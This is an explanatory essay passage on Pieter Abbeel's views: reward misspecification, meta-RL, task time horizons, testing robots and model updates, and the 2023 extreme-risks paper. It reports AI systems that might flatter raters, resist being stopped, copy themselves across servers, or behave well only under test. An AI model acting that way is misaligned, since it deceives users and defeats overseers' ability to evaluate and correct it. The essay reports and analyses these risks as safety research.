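### Alice, Rob and the lava

A year before the Fridman interview, Abbeel co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a proposal for robots whose reward is wrong. The paper gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well where there is only dirt and grass, but it doesn't penalise lava because she never thought of it. When Rob encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it follows the function literally.

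The proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. The robot assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of values Alice wrote down for the types of terrain, and $w^*$ is the list she wants. $\tilde\phi$ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows her written reward in the training environment, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot takes her to be. There was no lava in training, so the entry for lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. The formula multiplies lava's true value by that zero, so the value has no effect on the probability. Alice's reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, and the robot has to treat a terrible value as a real possibility.

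It then plans for the worst case. In an invented example, each step loses the robot one point, the direct route takes six steps, including one over lava, and a detour takes ten. A literal robot scores the routes at −6 and −10 and crosses the lava. If the true value of lava could be anything from −20 to +20, the direct route might score as low as −26, so a cautious robot takes the detour.

The method worked in simulated grid worlds where 5% of the test map was lava. Robots using it could avoid lava even when they had no lava detector, only 50 raw readings for each square. Every method did much worse when the reward depended on software that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, and could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest that it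 should ask its designer about such cases.

Abbeel didn't mention this work to Fridman, even though Fridman asked him about AI safety and brought up Stuart Russell, one of Abbeel's co-authors on the paper. The work would also have been relevant to the likeable robot. Suppose its designers reward it for being liked in half-hour trials. Those trials are no evidence that the designers would want someone to spend six hours a day with it, so a robot that treated its reward as evidence would have a reason to check with them first. It would probably still flatter people, because flattery wins approval in the trials and the method assumes that the written reward works well there.

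## What did he say about general intelligence and safety?

When Fridman asked about AI safety in 2018, Abbeel mentioned the worry about machines smarter than people, but set it aside and talked about driving tests. Five years later he co-wrote a paper warning that people could permanently lose control of such machines. As background, in 2018 he still saw large gaps in machines' general intelligence. He thought they couldn't act sensibly over long periods, and he wasn't sure how well they generalised.

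### Five seconds, a day, a PhD

Abbeel had told Ng that deep RL mostly succeeded on problems where acting well for five seconds at a time was enough, and that a day-long skill was very different. He gave Fridman an even longer example, the years that follow a decision to do a PhD.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Abbeel discussed several ways to close this gap. Researchers had built systems that planned over long periods 20 or 30 years earlier, but they had to describe the world to those systems by hand because nothing connected the descriptions to camera images. Deep learning might now supply that connection. His own group had tried defining a high-level action as a choice that lets you predict a lot about the future. For example, someone who decides to drive to a gas station has more or less settled where they will be in five minutes. The group had a lot of trouble getting this to work.

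They then asked what they wanted such a hierarchy for. The answer was better credit assignment, and so faster learning, which they decided to train for directly. This led to the method that Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, describe, with Abbeel as a co-author. It trains a policy to be good at learning new tasks:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i(\pi_\theta,M)\Big]$$

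Here $M$ is one task, such as a maze, $\rho$ is the distribution that tasks come from, and $R_i$ is the score on the $i$-th of $n$ attempts. Because the total covers every attempt, exploring on the first one can raise it by making later ones quicker. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next and keeps it between attempts at the same maze. It also receives its last action and reward. Ordinary RL adjusts the network's weights slowly over many mazes. In a new maze, the weights stay fixed and all the learning happens in the network's memory.

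The best trained network took an average of 52.4 steps to find the target the first time in a new small maze and 39.1 the second time. Sometimes it didn't retain the target's location and searched again. Abbeel told Fridman that the network moved steadily down hallways, chose a direction at junctions and avoided places it had already visited, although nobody had designed a hierarchy into it. He called this "some sign of life" and said it didn't yet scale to the real world.

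One of the simpler tests shows why. The network had to find the best of several slot machines with unknown odds. With 500 pulls, it got about 97% of the way from random play to the Gittins index, a near-optimal mathematical method, when there were five machines, but only 88% when there were 50. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, it matched that method's performance. So the network could represent a good learning strategy, but RL had failed to find it. RL² had moved the credit assignment problem into the slow outer stage without solving it. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless places the idea on the path to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

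### How long a task can machines finish now?

The research group METR measures progress on long tasks with the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the update found recent models can finish tasks of about one working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

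If a PhD takes 10,000 hours, it is 250 times as long as a 40-hour week, or about eight doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a rough extrapolation (not METR's) reaches 10,000 hours in the spring of 2029.

Two reanalyses help show how far to trust this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, and that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, that shift would move the 2029 date by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a harder problem, which is that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Nobody knows whether the steps from a week to a PhD are equally hard.

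A long task is also different from a PhD. METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and Faisal reports that models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Abbeel was right about the RL of 2018, but on computers much of the obstacle he described has since gone, at least for work with answers that someone can check, which doesn't include choosing a thesis topic.

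### A new mass enters the solar system

Fridman also asked how much progress AI had made in transferring knowledge from one task to another. Abbeel said he was "pretty torn". One reason for hope was AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Researchers soon found they could adapt it to other visual tasks, which he thought was often a bigger deal than the original result. Recent language models from OpenAI and Google also seemed to transfer what they had learned, and he suspected that training a big enough model on enough things would improve transfer further.

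His doubts came from an example he had heard elsewhere, perhaps from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A deep network could learn to predict how the planets move, but it would probably fail if a massive new object entered the solar system. Newton's law of gravity would not:

$$a_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{G\,m_j\,(x_j-x_i)}{\lvert x_j-x_i\rvert^{3}}$$

The acceleration $a_i$ of each planet is the sum of the pulls from all the other bodies, which depend on their masses $m_j$, their positions $x_j$ and a constant $G$. A new star adds one term to each sum, and the law still holds. A network that has only learned that Mars returns to the same place every 687 days can't account for the star's effect. Abbeel said that physicists get this kind of generalisation by looking for the simplest explanation. He said deep learning research hadn't focused much on this, and he wasn't sure that it should.

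He was more hopeful about finding a general-purpose building block. People who are blind can use the visual part of the brain for other functions, which suggested to him that much of the brain is modular. He thought that if researchers could design something equally modular, they could probably make it more capable just by making it bigger.

Three years later he had a result that looked a little like this, and he told *Gradient Dissent* that it was perhaps the most surprising finding from his own research that year. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, a language model trained only on text, and froze its main layers. They trained less than 0.1% of its parameters, mostly at the input and output, to sort small photographs into ten categories. The frozen model got 72.1% right, compared with 70.3% for a network of the same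 type that they trained fully on the photographs.

The comparison favored the frozen model, which had 36 layers, while the other had three. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, then found a bigger problem with the original experiments, which had mostly used a single learning rate (the size of each training step). When Rothermel and colleagues chose the best rate for each 12-layer network, the frozen model scored 66.3% and the one trained from scratch scored 77.8%.

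Their paper appeared a month before Abbeel's interview, in which he said that training the whole network is better. But he was surprised that the frozen model worked at all, because it suggested a general ability to recognise patterns across the senses. The results partly support this. A frozen network with random layers scored 61.8%, and learning from text added 4.5 points. But pure guessing would score 10%, so much of the improvement over guessing came from the network's design.

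### Evolution and emotion

In 2021, a listener of the SuperDataScience podcast asked whether artificial general intelligence should imitate human emotions. Abbeel answered that evolution on Earth is the only proof of concept for general intelligence. Nobody wants to simulate billions of years of evolution, he said, so the question is which shortcuts to take. Designers could build emotions in, or put agents in environments where having emotions helps them perform better.

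He suspected agents would learn emotion without a special design, though they might need special data or situations. Learning takes longer than hard-coding, but he thought it often gives more robust results.

This is plausible as a claim about behaviour, because an agent that does better by showing concern will probably learn to show it. In his answer, he didn't discuss whether the agent would feel anything.

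### Would a driving test be enough?

Fridman's question about safety was partly about robots in the physical world, and Abbeel focused on what happens when a robot makes a mistake. He said a robot is strong and can do a lot of damage without anyone intending it. He distinguished this practical problem from the long-term concern that "AI is smarter than us and now what do we do?"

He then described the driving test in suburban California, where the learner drives around the block, handles a stop sign, pulls over and is pretty much done. He would not trust a self-driving car just because it had passed that test, yet the test seems to work for people, who then drive a million or even ten million miles between accidents. He repeated the comparison on *Gradient Dissent* in 2021 to explain why a video of a robot doing one impressive thing misleads people.

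Abbeel didn't explain why the test works for people. One likely reason is that the examiner can assume a learner already knows what a child is, that a child may be following a ball into the road, and that crashing hurts, so the test only has to check what is new. A network that stops properly at signs may have learned nothing else.

Without a short test, the alternative is to count accidents. The following arithmetic is not Abbeel's. If a car has $\lambda$ accidents per mile on average, and they happen independently, the chance of none in $m$ miles is

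$$P(\text{no accidents})=e^{-\lambda m}$$

A car that averages one accident per million miles has about a 5% chance of driving three million miles without one. A car therefore has to drive that far without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below one per million miles. At Abbeel's higher figure of ten million miles per accident, it has to drive 30 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would cover three million miles in six weeks.

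That result applies only to the software that did the driving. Abbeel asked how anyone could know that an update was better at everything and that no "bad things creep into it". He saw no real solution. Testing an update takes even more driving, because the tester has to compare two small accident rates. To have an 80% chance of catching an update that doubled the rate from one per million miles to two, each version would need to drive about 18 million miles, which would take too long for a company that updates its software every month.

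He pointed out that robots are easier to test than people, who don't want to take tests all the time. Developers can test identical copies of a robot as often as they like, and simulation helps too. Both methods are good at checking that an old mistake hasn't returned, but much worse at finding one nobody has imagined.

His earlier warning to Ng about cars that rely on RL alone was about training. He told Ng there were two safety problems: how to learn safely, and how to keep learning once a system is already good. With Fridman, he added a third, how to know when the learning had worked.

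### Testing an updated model in 2026

Developers of general AI models now face the same problem with every release, and they often let outsiders test a model first. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (METR, 2026) describes a recent case. METR used the model through Anthropic's API and received some further information from the company. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

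METR's evaluation was more thorough than a drive around the block, but METR was asking a different question from Abbeel's. It assessed how capable the new model was at AI research, and a model can improve at that while getting worse at something else. The evaluation also wasn't fully independent. METR wasn't paid and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary first, and METR based its conclusions partly on what the company told it.

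### Kind to one's own tribe

Fridman asked whether kindness comes naturally to people and AI systems or is hard to find among all the ways they could behave. Abbeel said of people that evolution has given them a dislike of pain, hunger and thirst, which makes their later learning easier. It also seems to have made them want to get along, while staying territorial and tribal. They are good to their own tribe, he said, but "need to be taught to be nice to other tribes". He added that he was no expert in anthropology. When Fridman mentioned Steven Pinker's argument that violence has declined over history, Abbeel said he hoped Pinker was right.

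This fits his idea of training a robot to be liked, though he didn't apply it to machines himself. Such a robot would learn to be good to the people who rate it, but its reward wouldn't teach it to be considerate towards a neighbour who never rates it.

### The paper on extreme risks

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) addresses the concern that Abbeel had set aside. Abbeel is the fifth of its 25 authors, who also include Stuart Russell. They first posted the paper in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

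Abbeel and his co-authors say that AI could outperform people in many critical areas within this decade or the next, and that companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own. Such systems may pursue the wrong goals, because a reward usually fails to capture everything its designers want and because training never covers every situation. Abbeel had helped to make both points in *Inverse Reward Design* six years earlier. The new paper adds that a capable system with a bad goal might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and resist attempts to stop it. At worst, this could lead to human extinction.

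They call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They want governments to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors deep access to the most powerful models from the start of development. Governments should also be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Stricter rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, so that people who disagree about the pace of progress can still agree on the policy.

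The paper's view of testing is close to what Abbeel told Fridman. Bengio and colleagues write that evaluations can sometimes reveal dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", since a model may do in a slightly different setting what it failed to do in the test. They add that an advanced system might behave well only because it is being tested, a difficulty Abbeel's robots didn't have. They propose putting the burden of proof on developers. As in aviation, a company would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system keeps risks within acceptable limits. This requirement might one day apply to the team Abbeel now leads at Amazon.

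He may have changed his mind between 2018 and 2023. In 2018 he thought that acting over long periods was completely beyond current RL, and someone who believes that has little reason to worry yet about machines pursuing their own plans. By October 2023 GPT-4 had been out for seven months, and the paper describes how quickly developers had adapted it to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments.

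Abbeel may also have been concerned all along, and nobody pressed him. Fridman asked a question that invited an answer about engineering, then moved on to kindness without following up on the worry Abbeel had raised himself. In 2021, Krohn and Biewald mostly asked about robots, research and starting companies. Abbeel had already worked with Russell on rewards that go wrong, so that part of the argument can't have been new to him.

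Both explanations could be true. He probably knew for years how a system could end up with the wrong goal, and later came to think that such a system might soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. A joint paper is limited evidence of that change in his view, because it shows what 25 people were willing to sign, not how strongly each felt.
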